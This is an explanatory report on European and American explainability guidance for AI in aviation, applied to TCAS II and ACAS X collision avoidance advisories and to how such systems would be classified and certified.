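# Explainable AI guidelines in aviation and their application to collision avoidance advisories

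## How collision avoidance advisories work and who needs them explained

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It is the last of three layers of protection. Planners first design routes and limit traffic so that few conflicts arise, and controllers on the ground then keep aircraft a set distance apart. The onboard system works independently of the controllers, in case the other layers fail. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, accidents drove the technology's development. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. After a collision over San Diego in 1978, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).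 After another over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS II compulsory for some categories of aircraft. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry it.

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand, and anyone with the specification can trace an alert to the rule behind it. The newer ACAS X family takes its advisories from a large table that a computer worked out in advance, and researchers have tried replacing the table with neural networks. Aviation authorities have begun to ask how people can understand such systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and has since extended it, with explainability as one of its central demands. That demand is hard to meet in collision avoidance because pilots have only seconds to act, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail and have months to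 study it.

### One encounter, from detection to "clear of conflict"

In this example, two airliners with TCAS II are flying level at 8,000 feet towards each other because somebody has made a mistake. The FAA's advisory circular AC 90-120, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), gives the times and steps that follow.

TCAS II detects other aircraft through their transponders, radios that answer interrogations. It picks up the signals that nearby transponders broadcast unprompted, then interrogates each transponder in turn. The replies yield the other aircraft's range and bearing and, if the transponder reports it, its altitude. The nominal reach is at least 14 nautical miles. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and an aircraft that reports no altitude can set off an early alert but never an instruction to manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL gives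 the example of a Boeing 737 and a business jet, both with TCAS II, that collided over Brazil in 2006 because the business jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

From the ranges TCAS II estimates the time left until the closest point of approach, the moment at which the two aircraft will be nearest. Engineers write this time as the Greek letter tau. In its basic form it is the range divided by the closing speed, a measure that the American scientist John Morrel proposed in 1956:

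τ = range / closing speed

Two aircraft 5.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 500 knots have a tau of about 40 seconds. A threshold in seconds gives the crew the same warning of a fast jet as of a slow light aircraft, which a threshold in miles would not. It works badly when two aircraft drift together slowly, since tau then stays long even at close range, so the rules add fixed distances. At 8,000 feet these are 0.55 nautical miles horizontally and 600 feet vertically for an instruction to manoeuvre. The time thresholds grow with altitude:

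| Own altitude | Traffic advisory, seconds before closest approach | Resolution advisory, seconds before closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 500–1,000 ft above ground | 20 | none |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 | 35 |

At 40 seconds, each crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and sees the other aircraft turn into an amber circle on the traffic display. This is the traffic advisory (TA), which the European Union's (2025) regulation on airborne collision avoidance defines as an indication that the proximity of another aircraft is a potential threat. The crew should look for the aircraft and prepare for what may follow, but should not leave their cleared path because of a TA alone. According to the FAA, the bearing on the display is too rough to steer by, and an aircraft converging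 at 90 degrees can appear to converge at 45. In some encounters, mostly those with a high vertical closing speed, no TA comes first.

The resolution advisory (RA) follows at 25 seconds. TCAS II projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach, compares a climb with a descent, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It selects the mildest manoeuvre that achieves the required distance, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. One crew hears "Climb, climb", and their vertical speed indicator shows a green arc to fly, normally at 1,500 feet per minute, and red arcs to avoid. Other RAs only forbid certain vertical speeds and require no change if the aircraft is already outside them. The crew can see the other aircraft's relative altitude and whether it is climbing or descending. The alert does not include the projected miss distance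 or the manoeuvres that TCAS II rejected.

The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. Whichever system first classes the other aircraft as a threat selects a direction and transmits it over the transponder link, and the other aircraft's system then rules out any advisory in that direction. If both systems select the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. According to EUROCONTROL, both aircraft receive a resolution advisory (RA) in only 16 per cent of cases. In 80 per cent, both have TCAS but only one receives an RA, and in the remaining 4 per cent the other aircraft has no TCAS.

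An RA can change while the crew is flying it. If the pilot responds slowly or the other aircraft manoeuvres so that the first RA will no longer work, the system strengthens it ("Increase climb") or reverses it ("Descend, descend NOW"). Once the vertical distance is sufficient, the system weakens the RA to "Level off". The current version, TCAS II version 7.1, can also detect when one of two coordinated aircraft is moving against its RA and reverse both advisories. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA, which gives the pilot time to comply, and at least four seconds remain before the closest approach, because a later reversal would leave little chance of a correct response.

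The crew hears "Clear of conflict" and returns to its clearance once the aircraft have passed and are moving apart, or earlier if the system finds that they will pass at a safe distance. But if a stall or ground-proximity warning sounds during an RA, or the aircraft descends below 1,000 feet above ground, the system drops the RA without this announcement. The crew then cannot tell from the RA's disappearance whether the danger has passed.

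Analysts count a failure when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which they call a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The FAA defines the term more broadly in incident reports, as any proximity of less than 500 feet or any case in which a pilot reports a collision hazard, so counts based on the two definitions are not comparable.

### What the pilot must do

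The FAA asks for an "instinctive, immediate reaction" to an RA. The pilot should respond to a first advisory within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, and to a strengthened or reversed advisory within 2.5 seconds, with 0.35 g. On some aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it and takes over if it fails to follow the advisory.

These figures leave pilots little time to spare. A pilot in level flight who begins to pull up at 0.25 g five seconds after the alert reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) about three seconds later. With 25 seconds' warning, as at 8,000 feet, the aircraft has gained roughly 460 feet by the closest point of approach. With the 15 seconds available near the ground, it has gained about 210 feet. If the pilot waited ten seconds there instead of five, the gain would be less than 90 feet, which is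 below the 100 feet in the definition of an NMAC. These estimates assume that the other aircraft stays level and that the advisory never changes, though a real system would probably strengthen it. Even so, any explanation that a pilot has to take in before moving the controls uses some of the time available to climb.

The duty to follow an RA overrides a controller's instruction, the right-of-way rules and the rules on keeping clear of cloud. Controllers often have older altitude data than the aircraft do, and they do not know about an RA until the crew reports it, with a message as short as "TCAS RA". After that report, the controller should not issue any contrary instruction. Once the aircraft has begun its manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft.

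EUROCONTROL describes two events behind the rule. In January 2001, near Yaizu, Japan, a Boeing 747 crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend although their RA called for a climb, while a DC-10 crew followed their own RA to descend. Violent last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people on board the two aircraft. In July 2002, the same conflict arose between a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 over Überlingen, Germany. The controller, unaware of the RAs, told the Tupolev to descend. Its pilot complied, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The version of TCAS II then in use also failed to reverse its advisories when two aircraft were both descending within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1 corrected this fault.

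The FAA's guidance permits only narrow exceptions to following an RA. A stall warning, windshear warning or "Pull up" terrain alert takes precedence over an RA. The pilot may decline an RA that would endanger the flight, and terrain or obstacles may call for judgement. The crew may also decline if they can see the other aircraft and ensure separation, but only if they have no doubt that it is the aircraft that triggered the RA, that it poses no collision hazard and that no other factors complicate the situation. Manoeuvring opposite to an RA is different from declining it, and could cause a collision because the other aircraft may be following a coordinated RA.

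That list does not include suspicion that the alert is false, although false alerts do occur. In rare cases a system tracks its own aircraft as a threat, or places another aircraft much closer than it is. The FAA accepts that crews may not have time to tell whether an alert is false, and asks them to report the event afterwards. It also rejects the common phrase "nuisance alert", on the grounds that the system is working as designed and the crew should comply. Pilots therefore comply before they know the reason for an alert, and they may never learn it.

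Spoken advisories must be unmistakable to pilots. In TCAS II version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some increased it. EUROCONTROL cites a study that found 15 such opposite responses in French airspace during 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". A complete level-off is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than the situation requires, but the designers accepted this so that pilots would understand the instruction at once.

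### Hand-written rules and a computed table

Katz et al. (2025), in a survey of aircraft collision avoidance, emphasise TCAS and ACAS X as solutions that regulators have validated and accepted. TCAS II extrapolates tracks, compares the result with fixed thresholds and selects a manoeuvre by set criteria. ACAS X takes in new measurements about once a second and forms a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position and velocity, which allows for sensor error. It uses that distribution to look up the expected cost of each possible advisory, including no advisory, in a table that its designers computed beforehand with an optimisation method called dynamic programming. It then adds costs calculated on board and selects the option with the lowest total cost. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation ED-256 Vol. II* (2018) accordingly divides the design into a surveillance and tracking module and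 a threat resolution module. The costs weigh the risk of collision against needless disruption, so ACAS X can alert where TCAS II would not, and vice versa, as FlightGlobal's *European legislation clears aircraft to fly with ACAS Xa collision-avoidance systems* notes. An engineer can explain a TCAS II alert by saying that "tau fell below 25 seconds and the aircraft were too close in altitude", whereas the equivalent explanation for ACAS X is that "this advisory had the lowest expected cost", which is an average over a great many possible futures.

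Pilots see little difference between TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa, the airliner version, because the spoken and displayed advisories are nearly the same. The FAA expects ACAS Xa to issue fewer RAs while providing equivalent protection. Other variants serve other types of aircraft. The standards in the table come from RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and the dates are those of the current editions.

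| System | Intended use | Standard (RTCA / EUROCAE) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.1 | Airliners | DO-185B / ED-143, 2008 | In service |
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | DO-385A / ED-256A, 2023 | Permitted in the US and Europe |
| ACAS Xo | Option on Xa, for example for closely spaced parallel approaches | Same as Xa | Permitted in the US and Europe; no European operating rules in April 2025 |
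| ACAS Xu | Uncrewed aircraft | DO-386 / ED-275, 2020 | Not approved in European airspace in April 2025 |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | DO-396, 2022 / none | Not approved in European airspace in April 2025 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | In development in April 2025 | Prototype |
| ACAS Xp | General aviation, listening only | None | Possible future system |

ACAS Xu differs most from TCAS II because it also issues horizontal manoeuvres. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes it as a design for platforms with widely different sensors and performance.

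It is easier to establish that ACAS Xa is permitted than whether it is in use. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, set out provisions for it in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, applicable from November 2022. The European Union (2025) has accepted it since 10 March 2025 as an alternative to version 7.1 on turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats. A month later, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had given no certain supply date. For late 2026, it is safest to assume that airline pilots still use TCAS II.

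The January 2025 collision near Washington between a regional jet and an army helicopter, which killed 67 people, has led to pressure for wider adoption. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, written a year later, reports that in an FAA simulation, a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter issued a TA 73 seconds before impact. Neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa would have issued an RA, because both suppress RAs so close to the ground. One of two competing bills in Congress has provisions on ACAS Xa and Xr, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. Committee leaders announced a compromise on 17 November 2026, described in AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. It would require equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, but it was not yet law.

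### Who needs an explanation, and of what

EASA's definition stands in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which is guidance without binding force. AI explainability is the capability to give a human "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI or machine-learning application produces its results, at an appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing. EASA keeps the word "explanation" for the information itself. The definition fixes no amount of detail and no number of seconds. Both depend on who is asking, and EASA names four groups:

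- People who develop the application, such as system and software engineers and data scientists.
- People who approve or certify it.
- People who work with it in operation, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers.
- People who analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators.

EASA derives two kinds of explainability from these groups. *Operational explainability* helps end users trust the system appropriately, anticipate its behaviour and understand its decisions. *Development and post-operations explainability* serves everyone else, whom EASA groups together because they share an interest in the system's inner workings: how inputs cause outputs, what the model's limits are, whether its data contain bias, in which conditions it performs poorly, and what it did before an accident. When EASA describes the two kinds separately, it mentions timing only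 for the operational one.

The grouping mostly fits the encounter at 8,000 feet. The developer wants to know whether the table ever advises a climb into the other aircraft's path, the certifier wants evidence that it does not, and the investigator wants to know why this crew heard "Descend" when they did. All three have time to study an explanation, but the flight crew has to act quickly and, under current guidance, is expected to comply with an advisory before understanding it. Controllers fit the grouping least well. EASA counts them among the end users, but the controller at Überlingen did not know that an advisory had been issued.

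Explanations also differ in what they explain. EASA distinguishes information that makes a model interpretable from information on how the system reached its results. Researchers often call the first a global explanation, which covers the whole model, and the second a local explanation, which covers a single output. For ACAS X, a global explanation might be a map of all the relative positions and speeds at which the table favours "Climb". A local explanation would show, for one second of one flight, where the system estimated the other aircraft to be, how certain that estimate was, and how each rejected advisory scored.

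EASA associates interpretable models with specialists and explained results with end users, but in collision avoidance, specialists and end users each need both. An investigator, who belongs to the post-operations group, mainly wants a local explanation of a particular advisory. A pilot has no time for a local explanation in the air but can use a global explanation of the system's behavior in training, for example to learn that a late response leads to a stronger advisory or that a reversed RA is unlikely to reverse again.

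A map of the advisory table cannot replace an explanation of a single alert, or the reverse. The map may show "Climb" as the best advisory for a geometry in which the crew heard "Descend", because the other aircraft had already announced a climb and the coordination rules had excluded that option. An investigator with only the map would suspect a fault. A certifier with only explanations of single alerts, however good, could not tell from them how the system would behave in encounters that nobody has yet flown.

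## Finding out which guidance applies and how binding it is

An applicant seeking approval for an AI-based collision avoidance system in December 2026 will find plenty of guidance on explainability but very little law. EASA has produced three issues of its Concept Paper and one set of draft specifications, the FAA has a roadmap, and an industry committee has been working on a standard since 2019. None of these binds applicants in general, but EASA can make parts of its guidance compulsory for a single project. An applicant therefore needs to know which text EASA is likely to use and what could replace it before the project ends.

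The question matters most for new designs. A manufacturer of ACAS Xa equipment can follow the RTCA and EUROCAE standards, which European and American rules already accept, but one that replaces the advisory table with a neural network departs from those standards and has to agree with the authority on what will count as evidence.

### How guidance acquires legal force in Europe

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the Basic Regulation, is the top layer of European aviation law. It sets the essential requirements and gives EASA its powers. The European Commission adopts more detailed regulations under it, which are also binding. EASA's certification specifications bind an applicant once EASA includes them in the list of requirements for a particular product. Its acceptable means of compliance describe one way to meet a requirement, and an applicant may propose another. Its guidance material is only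 explanatory. When EASA wants to change any of this, it first publishes a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), a draft for comment that has no legal force.

A concept paper is not part of this system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a post by the blogger mefby that summarises the opening chapters of the latest issue, quotes EASA's statement that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

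A concept paper can still become binding on one applicant through a special condition, an extra requirement that EASA sets when a product has novel features that existing specifications do not cover. In the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), Patrick Ky, then its executive director, wrote that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Issue 2 was only a consultation draft at the time, so EASA may also apply Proposed Issue 3 before it is final.

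EASA has given no general rule on which issue of its guidance applies to a project that starts under one issue and finishes under another. The special condition determines this for each project, so an applicant would benefit from asking for its text before fixing the design of the display or the data recorder.

### What changed across the three issues of the Concept Paper

EASA set up a task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. Issue 1 of the Concept Paper followed in December 2021. It covered machine learning at AI level 1, where the system assists a person who makes every decision, and it treated explainability as a single topic.

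Issue 2, published on 6 March 2024, added level 2, where the system can decide or act under human oversight. EASA (2024) also announced a deeper treatment of explainability and split the subject between two chapters. The AI assurance chapter covers development and post-operations explainability, along with the evidence that developers built and tested the model properly. The human factors chapter covers operational explainability, along with the design of displays and the division of tasks. This split matters to applicants when they read other documents, because some cover AI assurance but not human factors.

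EASA published Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper foreseen under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance in three directions:

- *Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward.
- *Symbolic AI*, in which a program draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules.
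- *Level 3*, or advanced automation, in which the human end user may be at a distance or absent.

The first two additions bring the guidance closer to ACAS X. Reinforcement learning is mathematically close to dynamic programming, the method that produced the advisory table. Waller's slides on the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "search and optimisation methods" among the symbolic techniques that need guidance. EASA's 2023 roadmap placed the same methods in a separate statistical category. Issue 2, which deals with machine learning, fits the table less well.

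Proposed Issue 3 seems to change little about explainability. According to mefby's post, EASA keeps the division into operational and development explainability. The post covers only the foreword and introduction, so it is good evidence for the overall scheme but no evidence for the individual objectives, which an applicant must take from the paper itself.

Operational explainability assumes that someone is there to receive the explanation, which creates a difficulty at Level 3 that Issue 2 did not face. For this level, EASA proposes *remote oversight*, in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a person.

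If an uncrewed aircraft avoids other traffic by itself, a remote supervisor who receives an alert 25 seconds before the closest approach has no more time than a pilot and probably knows less about the situation. Under delegated oversight, nobody can use an explanation during the encounter. People can examine the system's reasoning only before or after the flight, so they must rely entirely on development and post-operations explainability.

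EASA also proposes to give credit for what it calls a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered the effects of a system's failure and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. An applicant who demonstrates an overall gain in safety could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and a governance board would judge each case. Collision avoidance is an obvious candidate because its only purpose is to prevent accidents. Higher assurance levels require deeper AI assurance work, so a lower level could also reduce the technical explanation that an applicant must give certifiers.

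### The first proposed specifications

EASA published NPA 2025-07, the first draft of the rules that the concept papers prepare for, on 10 November 2025. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its full title, which describes "detailed specifications and associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material" on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the NPA prepares for requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, which correspond to levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that it covers data-driven AI. The draft specifications are therefore narrower than Proposed Issue 3 and would not cover level 3 systems or purely symbolic ones.

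The consultation was due to last three months, but the comment period didn't close until March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of 10 September.

The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability as one element of the framework, alongside technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

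The definition in Issue 2 includes two elements that the 2026 summary omits and that matter for collision avoidance: information on *how* the application produces its results, and appropriate timing. A manual that describes what the system does, when it may fail and what each advisory means would largely satisfy the summary. Under Issue 2, an applicant would also have to consider whether the pilot should learn how the system reached a particular advisory, and when. A one-line summary for foreign regulators is weak evidence that EASA has dropped these demands, but an applicant should compare the draft specifications with Issue 2 line by line on both points.

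Waller's slides show where each ethics objective in the Concept Paper should go. They move overreliance on the system to human factors, and interaction with AI to explainability. The list of explainability objectives may therefore grow as EASA turns its guidance into rules, even if the definition stays the same.

The specifications also need a second proposal before they can take full effect. NPA 2025-07 is deliberately general and applies to every aviation sector. EASA told Halldale that a second NPA "will link the generic regulatory framework to existing aviation regulations". EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking task, RMT.0742, list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes, among others. They also name the holders of design and equipment approvals among the affected parties, which would include manufacturers of collision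 avoidance units. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but on 10 September AVweb still described it as forthcoming. Until it appears, nobody can tell which specifications would apply to collision avoidance equipment and which to the airline that uses it. An applicant should check the status of RMT.0742 again before submitting a certification plan.

### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 contains the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Companies in many sectors must meet these requirements directly, but aviation companies will meet them through aviation law.

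Annex I of the EU AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. Article 2 exempts products covered by the Section B laws, including aircraft, cars, ships and trains, from nearly all of the Act's provisions. The provisions that still apply include a group of articles that amend the sectoral laws. Article 108, which covers aviation, amends the Basic Regulation to require the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts rules on AI systems that are safety components. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA expected this duty to cover airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that part of the Act.

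The Act affects airliners as well as drones, though this is not clear from Annex I alone. As adopted in 2024, the annex's entry for the Basic Regulation covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, but Article 108 also amends the provisions on the airworthiness of crewed aircraft. A collision avoidance system on an airliner therefore comes under the same duty as one on a drone, provided that it counts as AI and as a safety component.

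"Take into account" is weaker than "apply". Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply directly to a collision avoidance system, so a manufacturer cannot break them by selling one. They do indicate what aviation rules are likely to contain.

Article 13, on transparency, requires a system to be designed so that its deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. For an airliner, the deployer would presumably be the airline. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, give information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not require an on-screen explanation at the moment of an advisory, so manuals and training could provide much of the explanation.

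Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to reconcile with collision avoidance. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override it;
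- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Operating rules let a pilot refuse an RA only in narrow cases. Training pilots to question each advisory as a form of oversight would contradict the lesson regulators drew from the Überlingen collision.

The law leaves room for a solution, since Article 14 ties oversight to the risks and context of use, and Article 108 only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account. Rules could place most of the oversight outside the encounter, in design approval, training, the choice of when to switch the system to a mode without RAs, and the review of events afterwards. EASA's September paper partly supports this reading. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It does not resolve how a right to override fits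 with a duty to comply, so an applicant has to propose an answer.

### The American position

The FAA's main document, its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, is a plan for developing methods and sets no requirements for applicants. AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that the 31-page document appeared four years after EASA's first roadmap. An FAA advisory committee had recommended creating a roadmap in 2022 to reduce uncertainty in the industry, and the FAA then met with companies and other regulators during 2023 and 2024.

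Conventional safety assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and the FAA concedes that such explanations "are not readily extendable to AI". EASA responds by asking for new kinds of explanation, while the FAA looks for other grounds for confidence. Existing regulations require any aircraft system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA wants to keep these regulations wherever they are adequate, and it holds the designer responsible for showing that an AI system meets them.

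The Roadmap also addresses pilots, in a principle the FAA calls "avoid personification". Pilots need a solid understanding of how automation works, its modes and how it can fail. They should treat a system containing AI as a system, and "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". In the terms of the previous section, this calls for a global explanation, which a pilot can learn in training, rather than a local explanation of each output. The FAA would handle problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human factors problems, unless AI introduces risks that other automation does not.

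Neither the Roadmap's seven guiding principles nor the five areas of work in its summary require explainability. They do not state who should receive an explanation, how detailed it should be or how quickly it should arrive. This omission matters little in the seconds after an RA, since the FAA already expects pilots to respond before they know the reason. It matters more afterwards, because an investigator who wants to know why a learned model selected "Descend" depends on what the designer decided to record and make intelligible. The principles give the designer no direction on either.

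The Roadmap mentions collision avoidance only briefly. The FAA writes that ACAS X replaced the scenario-based design of TCAS with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". This loosely describes a table that engineers computed by dynamic programming, but it suggests that the FAA sees ACAS X as an early product of AI methods. If so, the agency has accepted one such product through a conventional equipment standard, without a separate test of explainability. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. The table does not change in flight, so it falls in the first, easier category.

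Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned to tell applicants, in a policy statement expected at the end of 2024, to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a certification path early. Disclosing the use of AI is a much smaller duty than explaining its results. The agency would take a direct part in projects that use AI because of their "novel or unusual nature". American regulations use nearly the same words to define when the FAA may impose special conditions, so applicants there can expect to negotiate each project separately, much as in Europe.

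### What the joint industry standard covers

The FAA wants to adopt industry consensus standards where it can. The main candidate is a joint standard, published as ARP6983 by SAE International, an American standards body, and as ED-324 by EUROCAE. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, regulators will probably recognise the standard as a means of compliance with EASA's future framework. ARP6983/ED-324 would add a process for machine learning to DO-178C and DO-254, the established standards for airborne software and hardware.

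The standard is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a EUROCAE consultation had just opened. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. For an applicant in December, the standard may be published within weeks or be delayed again.

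The slides describe Draft 7, which the committee warned could change. The draft covers only models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stay fixed once in service. It applies only up to assurance level C and leaves out human factors and information security.

Under these limits, the draft covers training a neural network to reproduce the ACAS X table, because the network learns from known answers and can stay fixed in flight. It does not cover reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE does not expect its report on that gap until June 2027. Whatever the technique, an applicant cannot use the draft if the safety assessment assigns the function level A or B. EASA's proposed credit for a net safety benefit might lower a level B system to C, but neither EASA nor the committee has established that such a system would then qualify.

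The committee's reasons for writing a new standard concern explainability. People design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, and they can trace its source code to the requirements. They cannot directly understand the design of a machine-learning model or trace its low-level details to what the function needs. The draft compensates with requirements on performance, data quality and process. It also groups the models with their data processing so that engineers can assess them as one unit within an otherwise conventional system. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An engineer following this approach shows that the network gives acceptable answers often enough in the defined conditions, but need not explain any individual answer.

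Performance evidence of this kind helps a certifier resolve some questions about the model, but it does not help a pilot. An applicant who met every objective in the draft would still have to address operational explainability for EASA. The working group is preparing a separate report on human factors, ER-43, also due on 31 December 2026, but as a technical report it will not have the standing of a standard.

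### Choosing what to work from in December 2026

EASA, the FAA and the industry committee all accept that people cannot read a learned model the way they read code, but only EASA concludes that each audience should receive its own explanation. This makes its guidance the most demanding of the three. It is also the hardest to apply with certainty, because it leaves the amount of detail and the timing to judgement. An applicant seeking approval in both Europe and the United States can probably prepare one body of evidence on training data, performance and robustness. The work on what pilots should be told and the technical explanations for investigators will be needed mostly for European approval.

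For a level 1 or level 2 system that uses machine learning, Issue 2 of the Concept Paper is the best base because it is the latest issue EASA has completed. The applicant should also compare each planned explanation with NPA 2025-07, which is closest to the eventual rules. Proposed Issue 3 is needed for reinforcement learning, symbolic AI or level 3. EASA encourages early technical exchanges that bind neither side, where the applicant can ask which text a special condition would draw on. EASA's list of questions for these meetings includes how the applicant has dealt with "alerts, explanations, override and training".

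| Document | Status | Audience | Demand on explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 1, December 2021 | Replaced by Issue 2 | Applicants with level 1 machine learning | Explainability as a single topic |
| Concept Paper Issue 2, March 2024 | Complete; not binding unless EASA uses it in a special condition | Applicants with level 1 or 2 machine learning | Timely, relevant information for end users; technical detail for developers, certifiers, maintainers and investigators |
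| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | As Issue 2, plus reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 | The same two kinds of explainability; remote or delegated oversight at level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Draft; EASA's response to comments pending on 10 September 2026 | All aviation sectors, levels 1 and 2 | In EASA's summary, information on function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, suited to the context |
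| Second NPA under RMT.0742 | Still to come on 10 September 2026 | Each aviation domain | Would link the general specifications to existing regulations |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law since August 2024, but reaches aviation only through aviation rules | The Commission and EASA now; applicants later | Output that deployers can interpret; people able to understand, oversee and override the system |
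| FAA Roadmap, 2024 | Plan; not binding | FAA staff and industry | No separate requirement in its principles; pilots should understand modes, operation and malfunctions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in late October 2026; target 31 December 2026 | Developers of fixed, supervised models up to assurance level C | Evidence on performance, data and process; human factors out of scope |

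## Classifying the advisory system and setting its assurance level

Two classifications determine how much explanation EASA expects from an applicant. The AI level depends on how people and the system share authority, and the assurance level depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. A neural network that issues RAs has a fairly low AI level because a pilot flies the manoeuvre, but its assurance level is probably too high for EASA to accept at present, partly because the pilot must follow the RA. Neither classification applies to a system outside the scope of the guidance, so an applicant should first establish whether the system counts as AI.

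### Whether the system counts as AI

EASA's first roadmap defined AI as any technology that appears to emulate human performance. Issue 2 quotes the definition in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which covers technology that generates outputs such as recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. On its own, that wording would include TCAS II. The Act as adopted is narrower, because Article 3 requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 3 follows the Act's definition.

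TCAS II falls outside the adopted definition, although *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) calls its design a "rule-based, expert-system approach". That description can mislead because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition list expert systems among the techniques that can make a system AI. An expert system in that sense is a form of symbolic AI and draws its own conclusions, whereas the engineers of TCAS II wrote the conclusions into the code. Proposed Issue 3 makes the same distinction, according to mefby, and EASA states in Issue 2 that the document is not aimed at rule-based algorithms the agency has already certified.

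ACAS X is harder to classify. Engineers specified the costs and a computer worked out the advisories. One could fairly call that inferring how to generate an output. Katz and colleagues also link the proposals that led to ACAS X to the advent of modern machine learning and faster computers. But the computer used dynamic programming, which solves a model that engineers have written down and does not learn from examples.

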